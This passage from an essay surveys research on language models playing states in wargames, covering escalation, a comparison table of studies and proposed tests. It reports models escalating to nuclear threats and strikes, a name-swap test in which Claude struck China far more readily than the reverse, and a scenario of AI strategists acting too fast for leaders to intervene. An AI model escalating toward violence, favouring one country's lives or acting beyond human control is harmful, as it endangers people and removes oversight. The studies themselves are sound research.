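When the model wrote a discussion between the officials before deciding, its teams chose more actions, and more aggressive ones, than when it answered directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggressiveness, but took GPT-4o beyond it. Rival factions can't explain the effect, because one model wrote every line and the officials had no separate aims. The result suggests that a simulated state's behaviour can depend on how much text the model writes before it decides, which has no obvious counterpart in a government.

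A later study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), gives six models the same choices as groups of students, each playing a country, a union of countries or an organisation. In one exercise the players include the American disaster agency FEMA, the Red Cross, a power utility and Amazon. This is closer to the many-actors account, although each organisation is still a single player.

A direct test would put separate models with different goals inside one state. For example, three models could play the general staff, the foreign ministry and the finance ministry, with rankings of the policy options that together form a cycle. The test would be whether they could negotiate a policy that did not depend on the order of the votes.

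### Advisers, players and states

The three main studies support answers to different questions:

| Study | Models as advisers | One player with goals | Real states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Some support, for models of 2023 | Some support, from the games without stated goals | Almost none |
| Lamparth and colleagues | The best support, because humans did the same task | Little, because the teams only gave advice | A little, about how experts might advise |
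| Payne | Some support, especially on deadlines | The best support, under rules that reward escalation | Almost none |

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how American commanders in Europe could give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it how to deter an attack. Payne's results suggest that tests of such a model should vary the deadline, since GPT-5.2 would have looked safe in a test without one. But a model's choices when playing the part of Premier Beta might be quite different from the advice it would give a general. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without an auditable case that using it this way is safe. He thinks the games are useful today mainly for finding faults in the models.

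Simulations have a great advantage for studying a single player with goals because researchers can replace the leader and leave everything else unchanged, which historians can't do with Bethmann or Khrushchev. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne takes such contrasts as evidence against theories in which the balance of power determines what states do. They show that a player's character can matter a great deal in this game, but they don't measure how much real leaders differ.

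A model's goals are also hard to know, because training may have given it preferences that its instructions don't mention. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 averse to escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tries to identify models' goals by estimating a utility function for each of eight models in each of six roles, in a game about sovereignty over Greenland. Each estimate uses at least 1,613 observations, far more than any historian has for a real government. But League and Dawson, who ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

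The games are weakest as evidence about real states. They cannot test whether a state behaves like one agent, because the researchers assume that it does. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses such games to examine theories of international relations without claiming that the models mirror human decision-makers or states.

A model may also fail to adopt the goals of the country it plays. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, gave Claude the same crisis with the country names swapped. As the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but as China it never struck the United States. If the names made no difference, a split this lopsided in that direction would occur about once in 30,000 such experiments. This was an informal test with a single scenario, and a related bias in one version of Claude did not appear in another. Still, a model playing China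 may value American lives more highly because an American company trained it, which would not be true of a Chinese leader.

Comparing simulated moves with real ones could help show how realistic the simulations are. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* includes a comparison with territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. But even a close match would not show that each real government acted as a single agent, because a president acting alone and a divided cabinet can order the same blockade.

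A mismatch between the model's behavior and the state's might be more informative. One could give a model the German government's ranking of outcomes in July 1914 and its beliefs about Britain, and see whether it delayed passing on the Kaiser's "Halt in Belgrade" proposal, as Bethmann did. If it consistently passed the proposal on at once, that would be a reason to look for an explanation inside the German government. However, the test is weakened because the models' training data includes accounts of how the crisis ended.

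The games would become more realistic if governments let language models make their strategy. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines AI models trading dozens of moves a day on behalf of their countries, so fast that leaders are afraid to intervene. He bases this partly on his own experiments with three chatbots, which he calls anecdotal. A state that relied on models this way might still not be a single agent, because its army and foreign ministry could use models with different instructions.
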